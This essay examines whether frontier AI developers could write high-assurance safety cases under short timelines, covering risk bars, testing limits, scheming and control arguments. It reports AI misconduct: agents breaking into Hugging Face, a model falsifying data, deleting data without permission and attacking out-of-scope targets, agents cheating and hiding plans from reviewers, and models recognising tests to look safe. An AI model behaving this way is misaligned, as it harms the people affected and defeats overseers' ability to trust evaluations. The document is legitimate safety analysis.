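# Whether frontier AI developers will produce high-assurance safety cases under short timelines

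## What a safety case is, and the claim that developers will not make strong ones

A safety case is a written argument that uses evidence to show why a system is safe enough to be used in a particular way. Companies that run nuclear plants, railways and offshore petrochemical installations write them, often because a regulator must approve one before granting a licence. Since 2024, some researchers, governments and AI companies have wanted safety cases for the most capable AI systems. Before training or releasing a model, the developer would explain in writing why the model is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Nobody has yet shown how to write such an argument for AI that outperforms top human experts. If such AI arrives within a few years, developers may have to choose between waiting and going ahead without a safety case.

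A safety case for an office lift, for example, might claim that the lift will not fall with people inside, provided that it carries no more than eight passengers and an engineer services it twice a year. The argument is that the lift can fall only if the cables break and the emergency brake then fails to grip. If the cables break once in 10,000 years of service and the brake fails in one emergency out of 1,000, the lift would fall once in ten million years. The evidence is the load tests, brake trials and service records that support the two failure rates.

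The argument is easy to attack when it is laid out like this. Even if every test certificate is genuine, the conclusion may be wrong, because multiplying the two failure probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. One careless engineer could damage both the cables and the brake on the same visit.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: an objective, which sets what counts as safe enough; an argument; the evidence for it; and a scope, which sets the conditions under which the argument holds. The reviewer presumes that the system is unsafe until the developer argues convincingly otherwise. The paper sketches a case for a model that anyone with a free online account can use. The objective is to keep the chance that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. The argument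 is that the model is incapable of causing such an event. The evidence consists of tests of dangerous capabilities, expert advice on which capabilities would be dangerous, and reports from outsiders who attacked the system. The case expires, and the developer has to write a new one, once later improvements to the model exceed a stated margin. The sketch is an illustration, and the paper does not claim that such a case would be sound.

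A safety case must explain why a model's test results show that it is safe enough to release, but a developer can publish a hundred pages of scores without explaining this. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares this to aircraft safety. Engineers fire birds at engines, but nobody calls an aircraft safe merely because it did not crash during testing. Confidence in an aircraft comes from design decisions made throughout its development, and the bird test checks a few of them.

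A risk assessment is different from a safety case. In a risk assessment, engineers list the hazards, estimate how likely and how severe each one is, choose controls and record what risk remains. They may conclude that the risk is too high. In a safety case, the developer builds on that assessment to defend one particular conclusion, that the remaining risk is acceptable. Feakins and his co-authors warn that a safety case without a risk assessment behind it is "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a decision already made. They find signs of this in the AI literature. One published template attaches evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with no argument in between. Most authors examine the finished model at release and say little about how the developer built it.

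Feakins and colleagues trace safety cases to the UK nuclear industry, which formally introduced them in 1965. Elsewhere, companies usually showed that a plant was safe by following design rules. A run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s discredited that approach, because a company that had complied with every rule had little reason to look for dangers the rules left out. Safety cases then spread to energy, transport, defence and, more recently, self-driving cars. In March 2024, *Safety Cases*, by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, set out how a developer might write one for advanced AI, and that October Buhl and colleagues argued that companies and regulators should use them. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, built a research agenda around them, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind included them in their safety policies.

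Clymer and colleagues sort the possible arguments into four kinds, and most later work uses the same terms. An inability argument is that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. A control argument is that the system might cause one if left alone, but monitoring and restrictions would stop it. A trustworthiness argument is that the system would not cause one even though it could, because it reliably behaves as intended. A deference argument relies on the judgment of other AI systems that have been shown to be trustworthy. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through these in order as models grow more capable, since inability arguments stop being true. They graded sixteen concrete arguments on how soon a developer could make them, how much confidence they could give and how well they would carry over to very powerful systems, and none got full marks on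 all three.

### Greenblatt's forecast

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level. Buhl and colleagues count only the handful of firms that design and train the complete system, not businesses that build products on somebody else's model. Several of these developers have published a frontier safety policy, a set of rules specifying the safeguards required for each dangerous capability. The policies compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* also set conditions for halting development if the safeguards fall short. A safety case applies to a single system, while a policy applies to everything the company builds, and the safety case's author has to explain why following the policy makes that system safe enough.

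In January 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considered what would happen if frontier developers built the first Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TEDAI) and put it to use within four years. He gave them a less than 20% chance of producing high-assurance safety cases in that situation. TEDAI is his term for AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive work that a person could do remotely. By a high-assurance safety case, he means one strong enough to show that catastrophic risk is very low, for example under 0.25% over the developer's lifetime. He also thought it unlikely that any developer would refrain on its own from building TEDAI just because it could not make such a case.

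To count as succeeding, a developer needs an adequate case for every model capable enough to pose an existential risk, including the ones that precede TEDAI. A company that reached a good case by relying on dangerous earlier models would therefore count as having failed. Greenblatt allows an exception to his claim that companies will not refrain. He thinks some would if it became very clear that their models were badly misaligned, for instance because someone had caught one misbehaving.

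His reasoning comes down to four premises.

1. The bar is high. A case for TEDAI would have to deal with misaligned behaviour, with theft of the model, and with people, above all insiders, who use its labour to seize power, and the risk left over from all of them together would have to be tiny.
2. Misalignment cannot be ruled out in time. The hard part is scheming, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend while hiding this from them. In *How will we update about scheming?* (2025) Greenblatt put the chance that the first AIs able to replace top human experts are scheming at about 25%, and he doubts that known methods can bring such an estimate down far enough.
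3. Weights cannot be secured in time. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. Greenblatt thinks a case would very likely require protection against the highest-priority operations of the most capable states, which he expects no AI company to achieve in four years.
4. No company will wait. Closing these gaps would take many years, and a developer that stopped for so long while its competitors continued would cease to be a frontier developer. Greenblatt also thinks that a company notably more careful than its rivals probably should not stop, since it can use its own models to reduce the danger from theirs.

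Given the high bar, a safety case fails if developers fall short on either misalignment or weights, so the forecast does not need both premises. Someone who gave developers an even chance on each, and treated the two as independent, would put the chance of success at one in four, before accounting for insiders. To reject the forecast by a wide margin, one has to be confident that developers will succeed on both, or argue for a lower bar. The premise about waiting concerns how developers will behave, and it could be false even if all the others were true.

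The forecast applies only if timelines are short, meaning that TEDAI arrives within a few years. Greenblatt's four-year period ends in January 2029, so the forecast is unresolved. If no developer has built TEDAI by then, the forecast will not have been tested.

That outcome looks less likely than it did a year ago. Greenblatt began 2025 with about a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029, then cut it to about 15% (Redwood Research, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, 2025). By April 2026 he was back to a little under 30%, partly because models had progressed on very large software projects whose results are easy to check (Redwood Research, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*). AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports a similar shift by Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, who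 moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is the point at which a leading AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than give up AI for programming. These are personal estimates, and neither milestone is quite TEDAI. Still, two years before the deadline, Greenblatt thinks his condition is slightly more likely to be met than he did when he set it.

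### The case for incomplete cases

Most people who favour safety cases do not claim that developers could meet Greenblatt's standard today. Buhl and colleagues expect that convincing cases for much more capable systems will need research breakthroughs. They disagree with Greenblatt about the value of arguments that fall short of his standard. They think developers should be writing partial safety cases now, which cover only some of the risks or support only a weaker bound on them, partly because nobody will work out the method without practice.

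The first benefit they expect is better decisions. Senior managers who have to approve a release are often not close to the technical work, and a written argument lets them see which result matters, which they can't see from a stack of evaluation reports. It also helps when circumstances change. Suppose a case depends on a model refusing harmful requests at a certain rate. When somebody finds a new way around the refusals, a reviewer can trace which conclusion has lost its support, and the developer can check the assumed rate against the rate in actual use. Disagreements also become easier to locate, since a critic has to say which step fails.

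Joshua Clymer, lead author on the March 2024 framework, has said he expects most of the value to come from clearer thinking among researchers. He gives the example of a model that misbehaves too rarely for tests to catch, but often enough that it will happen once millions of people use the model. Researchers can overlook this problem if they only report test scores, but not if they have to argue from those scores that the model will be safe in deployment.

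Another argument for safety cases is that they give developers better incentives than fixed rules do. Fixed rules give a developer no reason to do more than they require, whereas a developer that must show risk is low benefits from any method that convincingly lowers it. A team that knows it must defend a model's safety can draft the safety case during training and see where evidence will be missing. The company also has a commercial motive, because a stronger case can justify a wider range of uses.

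OpenAI's conduct in 2026 gives this argument some support. In July its own AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 28 September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns from rewards for what it does. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". The guidelines ask for specific engineering work, which according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* includes tamper-proof records of what agents did and live monitoring that can pause a run before harm occurs. They do not cover deployment. In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases, that its new requirements were slowing releases,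 and that it had paused internal training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. All of this is the company's own account, and because the Hugging Face accident came first, it is hard to tell how much of the work resulted from the demand for safety cases.

Greenblatt accepts that such effects exist but thinks they are small, especially at the less responsible companies. He also worries that a researcher whose task is to argue that a model is safe will stop looking for reasons to think it dangerous. Feakins and colleagues reply that this describes a badly made safety case, and that established practice is to gather evidence about risk from the start of development. Data will not settle the matter soon. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work in the industries that already use them, though most practitioners there believe they do.

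OpenAI's pause also does not refute the premise that no company will wait. Greenblatt expected companies to accept short delays for safety, and his claim is about a wait of many years at a higher level of capability. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported OpenAI's 30 November proposal that all developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems, and that OpenAI gave the competitive disadvantage of pausing alone in September as a reason for common standards.

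## How much proof a high-assurance case would need

Greenblatt's bar of 0.25% is his guess at the risk a company could reasonably accept if nobody else were pressing it to go faster. Such a company could always make its AI safer by waiting another year, but about 0.7% of the world's population dies each year, and very capable AI might prevent many of those deaths. Another kind of catastrophe could also happen in the meantime. At some point the remaining risk is so small that the benefit of another year of safety work would not justify the delay.

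Greenblatt lists these considerations without a calculation, but rough arithmetic comes close to his figure. He guesses that an AI catastrophe would kill, on average, slightly less than half of all people. A 1.5% chance of catastrophe therefore means about as many expected deaths as ordinarily occur in a year. In rich countries only about 0.2% of people under 50 die each year, so for them the break-even risk is a little over 0.4%. Greenblatt also counts the loss of human control over the future, which lowers the break-even risk further. He has some sympathy for a bar of 1%.

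The 0.25% limit has to cover everything the company ever builds, whereas a safety case covers one system for a limited time. A company that expects to build ten dangerous models and gives each an equal share has to show that each one carries a risk below 0.025%. Greenblatt would prefer a single limit of 0.25% for the whole industry, since ten careful companies could otherwise impose ten times the risk of one. A company that made up a fifth of the industry would then be allowed a risk of 0.05% over its lifetime, or 0.005% for each of ten models.

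Greenblatt is referring to probabilities estimated by AI safety researchers whom companies and governments respect, not to the company's own estimates. He names Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, Paul Christiano, then at the US AI Safety Institute, and Geoffrey Irving of its British counterpart, and adds that readers could instead use his own views.

### How the bar compares with others

By the standards of other industries, 0.25% is lenient. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also started from ordinary death rates when it set its safety goals in 1986. Reactor accidents should add no more than a thousandth to a neighbour's existing risk of accidental death, an increase of about one in two million a year. Civil airliners are usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*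 (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that this still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. But an airliner carries a few hundred people, while a 0.25% chance of losing almost half of humanity amounts to nearly ten million expected deaths.

The sketch by Buhl and colleagues uses an illustrative limit of a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people, which is also much stricter than Greenblatt's limit. At that rate, a company would take 25,000 years to reach the total risk Greenblatt allows.

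The developers' policies that Greenblatt discussed in January 2025 gave no comparable figure. Anthropic's referred to "acceptable levels" of risk and OpenAI's required safeguards to reduce a model's risk to "medium", but neither gave a probability for those terms.

### What testing can show

Suppose a developer runs a model through *n* trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 0.25% takes 1,200 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.025% takes 12,000, neither of which is a large number for an automated test.

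The 0.25% figure is the chance of a catastrophe during a company's whole existence, so each trial would be one company lifetime, and nobody can run 1,200 of those. Developers have to test something smaller, such as whether the model sabotages a single task. If the model gets a million opportunities to do so in real use, and any one of them could lead to catastrophe, then staying under 0.025% requires a failure rate below 2.5 in ten billion per opportunity. Showing that would take 12 billion trials without a failure.

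Software engineers faced this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) considered a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers would wait over a million years, on average, to see a failure with one copy running, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli call a system "ultrareliable" if it fails less than once in ten million hours, and conclude that no feasible amount of testing can establish this. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) defends the same conclusion. Greenblatt's bar is also in the ultrareliable range, though it looks far less demanding, because 0.25% spread evenly over ten years is about three failures per hundred million hours.

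Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by asking what a rational observer should believe. Someone who initially knows nothing about a program and then watches it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only an even chance of lasting another 1,000. The observer can expect a million hours without failure after a 1,000-hour test only if they expected roughly that many before the test.

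Other evidence helps less than one might hope. If a development method has produced *n* systems and all were safe, Littlewood and Strigini calculate that an observer with no prior opinion should put the chance that the next one is safe at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). That is about 92% after ten successes, and reaching 99.75% would take 398. They also consider mathematical proofs, but these apply to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real world. Combining a good track record with a long test without failures should make an observer more confident than either would alone, but not dramatically more.

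Backups raise another difficulty, because it is hard to show that they fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagine three versions of a program, written by separate teams, that vote on each answer. Each version fails once in a million runs, and the system runs once a second. If the versions fail independently, the system fails about once in a hundred million hours. If they tend to fail together, its chance of failing in any given hour could be as high as 1%. To find out which, the engineers would need the same impossible amount of testing that the backups were supposed to avoid. Experiments have found that separately written programs do share failures, partly because some inputs are hard for every team. A developer that uses one AI to watch another should expect some shared failures too, especially if it trained both in similar ways.

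AI developers have an advantage over aircraft manufacturers because they can copy a model cheaply. A million copies running at once would log a hundred million hours in just over four days, enough to meet the 3/*n* rule for the hourly rate above. But the rule works only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. If a scheming model can recognise a test and behaves well whenever it does, its record will look the same as a trustworthy model's, and a million clean runs will give the developer no more evidence than one.

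### When the argument itself is wrong

A safety case can also fail because of a mistake in its reasoning. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, observe that when an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, the result is really the probability of disaster *if the calculation is right*. The reader has to add the possibility that it is wrong:

P(harm) = P(harm | sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | flawed) × P(flawed)

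Suppose that a safety case puts the risk from a company's models at 0.1%, well below Greenblatt's limit. A reviewer is 95% sure that the argument is sound and thinks that the risk would be 10% if it were not. The total risk is then 0.095% + 0.5%, or about 0.6%, more than twice the limit. Most of that comes from the chance that the argument is unsound, so lowering the 0.1% would do little to reduce the total. For the case to pass, the reviewer would have to be at least 98.5% sure that the argument is sound.

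That standard is hard for a long technical argument to meet. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model of retractions in biomedical journals, which implies that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. Retraction catches only the worst errors. Mistakes also happen when the stakes are high. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of four to eight megatons, but the actual yield was fifteen because they had left out a reaction involving one isotope of lithium.

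Ord and colleagues' main example is the safety of particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider began operating at Brookhaven National Laboratory, some people worried that it might create "strange matter" that would convert the Earth into more of the same. Physicists replied that cosmic rays produce similar collisions throughout the universe, and stars have survived them. One influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in that analysis. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being wrong, which is over a million times the upper bound it gave for the risk.

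The argument did contain a mistake, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed in 2005, when the collider had already been running for five years. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to discuss it. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower than the original.

If a safety argument turns out to be flawed, its readers go back to whatever they believed before they read it, which may be that the danger is small. Most physicists had little reason to expect a collider to destroy the Earth. Many AI safety researchers start with a much higher estimate of the risk from very capable AI, so a mistake in the safety case would matter more to them. Ord and colleagues use a similar point to answer the complaint that their reasoning would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil. Nobody knows of any way that dropping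 a pencil could end the world, so refusing to drop it seems just as likely to do so.

Extra arguments can reduce the problem. The later safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider at CERN used three. The first was that any black holes the collider made would evaporate. The second was that any that didn't evaporate would probably be unable to shed their electric charge, in which case the Earth would already have stopped similar black holes made by cosmic rays and survived. The third covered black holes that could both last and lose their charge. White dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to trap uncharged black holes, so their survival showed that such black holes could not quickly consume the Earth.

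Two independent arguments that are each 95% likely to be sound have a 0.25% chance of both being flawed. In the example above, a second argument would bring the total down to about 0.12%, which passes. This only works if the arguments are independent, and two arguments about an AI system could easily share an assumption, such as that the model behaves the same way whether or not it detects signs of testing.

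A very low probability estimate is therefore not convincing by itself. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the Large Hadron Collider analysis, cited probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. The chance that such an estimate is wrong is vastly greater than the probability it gives.

### Measuring confidence in an AI safety case

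In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to work out how confident a reader should be in one small part of a published template for arguing that a model could not seriously help cyberattackers. That part was the claim that if somebody used the model for a new type of attack, the developer would notice and take the model offline within seven days.

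This claim rests on seven components, all of which have to hold. Barrett and colleagues gave them made-up but plausible-looking confidence levels, including 60%, 90% and 80% for the three main pieces of evidence. Multiplying all seven levels gave 20% confidence in the claim. A more cautious method, which adds up the doubts about each component, gave 0%. To be 95% confident in the claim, a reader would need about 99.3% confidence in every component. To reach the 98.5% in the earlier example, they would need about 99.8%. A complete safety case has far more than seven components.

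The calculation gives a low result because every component must hold. Barrett and colleagues note that several arguments for the same claim could improve the result, as they did for the collider. The researchers also tried using language models instead of a panel of experts to estimate the probabilities. Outsiders can repeat these estimates more easily, but the estimates may still be inaccurate.

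Barrett and colleagues found one difficulty that more careful estimates may not fix. The template relies on monitoring because nobody can test a model for types of attack that nobody has thought of. But the developer can't judge whether the monitoring is good enough without estimating how much damage those unknown attacks could do before anyone noticed. They still recommend trying to estimate the numbers, because doing so shows a developer which doubts matter most.

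### Being safe and knowing it

A developer might be quite likely to build a safe system and still be unable to make a safety case. Imagine 80 out of 100 possible AI projects would turn out safe. If a reliable test could pick out the 80, their developers could make strong cases, and the other 20 could stop. Without such a test, all 100 developers face the same 20% risk, and none can make a case. Greenblatt thinks an 80% chance of safety may be much easier to reach than strong evidence of safety in 80% of possible outcomes. His forecast is about the evidence, so a developer that caused no harm only because it got lucky could still count as having failed.

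Convincing outsiders is even harder. An expert who spent months with the data might be personally satisfied that a model was safe, but a safety case has to give the reasons in writing, address every important objection and pass an audit by people who weren't involved. Greenblatt expects this to take substantially more evidence than persuading the expert would.

### Objections to the bar

The number is partly arbitrary, as Greenblatt's own sympathy for 1% shows. Someone who cares mainly about future generations would want a lower number, and someone who expects AI to cure most diseases soon might accept a higher one. The choice greatly affects how sure a reviewer must be that a safety case's argument is sound, as the table shows for the earlier case that puts the risk at 0.1%.

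| Bar | If a flawed argument means 1% risk | If it means 10% risk | If it means 25% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 83% | 98.5% | 99.4% |
| 1% | any level | 91% | 96% |
| 5% | any level | 51% | 80% |

If the bar is a 5% risk, a reviewer who thinks the risk would be 10% if the argument were flawed can approve the case while believing it is barely more likely than not to be sound. That may be a reason to choose the 5% bar, since it is more achievable, or to distrust it, since such a weak argument can meet it.

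The table also shows why disagreement among experts is a problem. Under the 0.25% bar, a reviewer who starts out relaxed about AI needs 83% confidence, and a worried one needs over 99%. They could agree about the quality of the same evidence and still reach opposite decisions. Greenblatt accepts that people's starting points will produce very different risk estimates, so he specifies whose estimates he means. But a company could reasonably ask why those researchers should decide.

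*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that contested probabilities are normal in risk management. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials either. When doing nothing also has consequences, somebody has to decide using rough expert judgment. This is a good reason to use uncertain estimates, but regulators still need a way to decide which expert to believe. A developer could at least report its result under several starting assumptions, so readers can see whether the decision depends on them.

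Others would avoid a single number, at least for now. Buhl and colleagues expect early safety cases to use qualitative goals and to become more quantitative as methods improve. Other industries often divide risks into three bands: unacceptable, acceptable, and a middle band in which the company must take every reasonable precaution. A goal can also be comparative, such as requiring a self-driving car to be at least as safe as a human driver.

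Even aviation relies on qualitative standards where it cannot measure risk. The one-in-a-billion requirement excludes software faults, and engineers instead follow a standard for developing aircraft software. *Design for Validation*, a NASA paper, reports that Britain's Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320 even though its head of avionics admitted that the authority could not fully verify the aircraft's software. Barrett and colleagues note that frontier AI has no equivalent standard. Developers could write one, but they would not yet have the years of service records that might show whether following it keeps people safe.

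Greenblatt agrees that a safety case for a risk limit of 1% or 5% would be easier to make than one for 0.25%. He does not think a looser limit would make safety cases viable if timelines are short, because he expects even a 5% case to require securing the model's weights against the most capable states.

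## Whether misalignment could be ruled out in time

Good behaviour is weak evidence that an AI is not scheming. An AI with the goals its developers intended will behave well in training and testing, but so will a schemer that expects to gain power by passing. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith argues that if doing well in training is a good way to gain power, a very wide variety of goals would lead an AI to do well in training. He put the chance of scheming at 25% for goal-directed AIs trained with standard methods and sophisticated enough to scheme. Greenblatt starts from the same figure.

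*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), an early attempt to build a safety case around this problem, set out how a developer might argue from test results that a model would not cause harm by scheming. It concluded that nobody had yet confidently met many of the assumptions such arguments need, and that doing so would take progress on several open research problems.

### From 25% to 0.25%

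The gap is easiest to see in odds. A 25% chance of scheming means odds of 3 to 1 against. New evidence multiplies those odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the evidence is if the AI is not scheming than if it is:

odds against (after) = odds against (before) × P(evidence | not scheming) / P(evidence | scheming)

Greenblatt imagines a case in which the AI's architecture makes scheming look less likely, and both the AI's own behaviour and experiments on models that researchers deliberately made deceptive are reassuring. He might then lower his probability of scheming to about 3%, or 32 to 1 against, which requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 11. He gives this roughly a 15% chance.

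A 0.25% chance is 399 to 1 against, so the developer needs a further ratio of about 12 (Greenblatt says 13). The full drop from 25% to 0.25% requires a ratio of 133.

If there is a 15% chance that Greenblatt's estimate falls to 3%, it has to average about 29% in the remaining cases, because nobody can consistently expect evidence to lower their estimate on average. If they did, they should lower it already. On his view, several more years of research would usually leave a developer about as worried as before.

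The developer could get the last factor of 12 by showing that a scheming AI would probably fail to do serious harm, rather than from evidence about the AI's goals. A 3% chance of scheming and a one-in-twelve chance that a schemer causes a catastrophe give a 0.25% risk of catastrophe from scheming. That would use up the whole allowance, leaving nothing for stolen weights or insiders who misuse the AI. If misalignment gets a third of the allowance, the required factor rises from 12 to 36.

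### Restricting the model, or looking inside it

A developer could make a control argument, based on restricting and monitoring the AI. Greenblatt thinks control could probably cut the risk from TEDAI fourfold without making the company uncompetitive. He considers a tenfold cut only somewhat more likely than not to be feasible. Companies would put the controls in place in a hurry, and it would be hard to be fully confident in the assumptions behind them.

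The table shows the risk that would remain, on the pessimistic assumption that a schemer without controls always causes a catastrophe. Greenblatt thinks other respected experts may be two to four times more optimistic than he is, and the middle row is for someone four times more optimistic.

| Chance of scheming | No controls | Fourfold cut | Tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 6% | 2.5% |
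| 6% | 6% | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| 3% | 3% | 0.75% | 0.3% |

Even with very favourable evidence and a tenfold cut, the developer narrowly misses the 0.25% bar. It would pass a 1% bar, even with only a fourfold cut. The premise about misalignment therefore depends on where the bar is set. At 1%, the premise can no longer be that even good evidence would fall short, only that the evidence probably won't be good enough.

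Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, might supply the missing factor. The most ambitious version would translate a whole model into algorithms that people can understand. Greenblatt thinks this is possible within four years but very unlikely. Simpler techniques might detect or remove malign intentions without explaining the whole model. But a developer would struggle to know whether such a technique worked, because nobody has a confirmed natural schemer to test it on, and a model trained to act like one may differ in ways that affect the result.

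### Whether AI could do the safety work

Four years of research might produce much more than four years' worth of work if AI does a lot of it. Greenblatt supposes, optimistically, that before TEDAI arrives there will be one year in which AI makes research three times as fast and another in which it makes research ten times as fast. Those two years would produce 13 years' worth of work, 11 more than usual. He assumes that half of this gain is lost because companies take time to adopt new tools, safety precautions slow them down, and safety research is harder to speed up than other research. That leaves about six extra years' worth of work, for a total of about ten.

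About five of the six extra years come from the tenfold year. An AI capable of that much research could also sabotage it, for instance by quietly weakening the methods that will later be used on its successor. Before relying on the AI's work, the developer needs a safety case showing that the AI did not sabotage it. Greenblatt doubts that such an AI would be even four times less likely to scheme than TEDAI. The developer therefore has to mostly solve the hard problem before it can use the five extra years to work on it, with only the one extra year that the weaker AIs provided. He suggests that when timelines are very short, the safety case for the tenfold AI could be harder to make than the one for TEDAI, because the tenfold AI can help only with the case for TEDAI.

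Research had sped up somewhat by late 2026. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported no sustained doubling in the pace of development that the company could attribute to AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR, which tests AI models, later estimated that AI was making Anthropic's AI research and development about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to 3 times. Greenblatt's year of threefold speedup may therefore be close. But these figures are for AI research in general, and safety research may be speeding up less.

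This circularity is easier to avoid when people can check the work without trusting whoever did it. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested this on ten known problems, including deception, flattery of users and giving in to jailbreaks. For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model, with about half an hour on one processor for each trial. A separate program scored the results on several public benchmarks and rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The agents never saw the test questions, and the team hid a further benchmark from them entirely.

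The best method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten problems, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on deception, while human researchers closed 20%. The comparison favors the agents, however, because the 28 researchers could spend up to eight hours on an idea but could not revise it after seeing results, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

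In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model than itself. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5's best attempt scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten problems, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This is close to what a developer would need if each generation of AI were to align the next. But Sonnet 5 was optimising its score on that same audit, so the 65% is weaker evidence than the results on the hidden benchmarks.

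A developer cannot tell from any of this whether a model is scheming. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, their results cover failures that a benchmark or an automated audit can measure, and a schemer would do well on both. They also did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. They expect slower progress on harder problems, because some failures may appear only after an AI has worked for days, while feedback on capabilities is easier to get. If they are right, Greenblatt may have been too optimistic in assuming that only half the speed-up would be lost.

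Monitors also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, usually by running the same method again in the hope of getting a better score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result. Although some agents tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer, Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not strongly trying to avoid detection, so catching them is weak evidence that the same monitors would catch an AI that was.

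Anthropic's other studies of automated research give mixed evidence. It reported that AI agents outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, a problem closer to that of overseeing TEDAI. It also found that teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents do.

### Tests that models recognise

A single test can supply the missing factor of 12 only if the developer is about 92% sure that a scheming model would have failed it. If there is a 50% chance that a schemer would see through every test of this kind, passing them all gives a likelihood ratio of at most two, no matter how many there are.

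Recent models often recognise when they are being tested. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deception, spent three days testing a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100, a rate about 200 times higher. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 41% of samples, compared with 28% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same setting. Astra's figure rose to 51% when it reasoned for as long as it could. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short testing period, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

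Developers have responded by making tests more realistic. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to a coding agent, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had Astra and Sol each write a new one while another model simulated the tools. A model asked to identify the genuine version chose Astra's simulated one 43% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Astra's reasoning still showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations.

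In that simulation OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 serious actions by Astra, such as deleting data without permission, and 73 by Sol. Astra still had 57% fewer flags when OpenAI left out every task where either model had shown awareness, so awareness that the model put into words does not explain the improvement. This is good evidence about average behaviour, which matters to users. Astra's 34 flags amount to about 630 per million tasks. The monitor gave neither model its higher grade, which was for actions that were part of a broader misaligned plan. By the 3/*n* rule, the rate of such actions is then below about one in 18,000 tasks, provided that the monitor would notice them and that a scheming model would act the same way in the simulation as in real use.

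The UK's AI Security Institute has doubts about the second assumption. It gave three Anthropic models realistic research work and found no sabotage. The models could not reliably tell replayed real tasks from the originals, but they could somewhat recognise the scenarios that were about safety. The institute also warns that its method might not catch a sophisticated model that commits sabotage only when confident of success. Such a model would misbehave in very few situations, and those are the hardest to stage convincingly.

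Awareness of a test can make a model look worse as well as better. When the institute gave Astra difficult simulated hacking exercises, it attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out access more explicitly. Astra's reasoning often raised the possibility that the environment was simulated. The institute could not tell how much this had influenced Astra's behavior, or whether Astra would also have attacked real targets.

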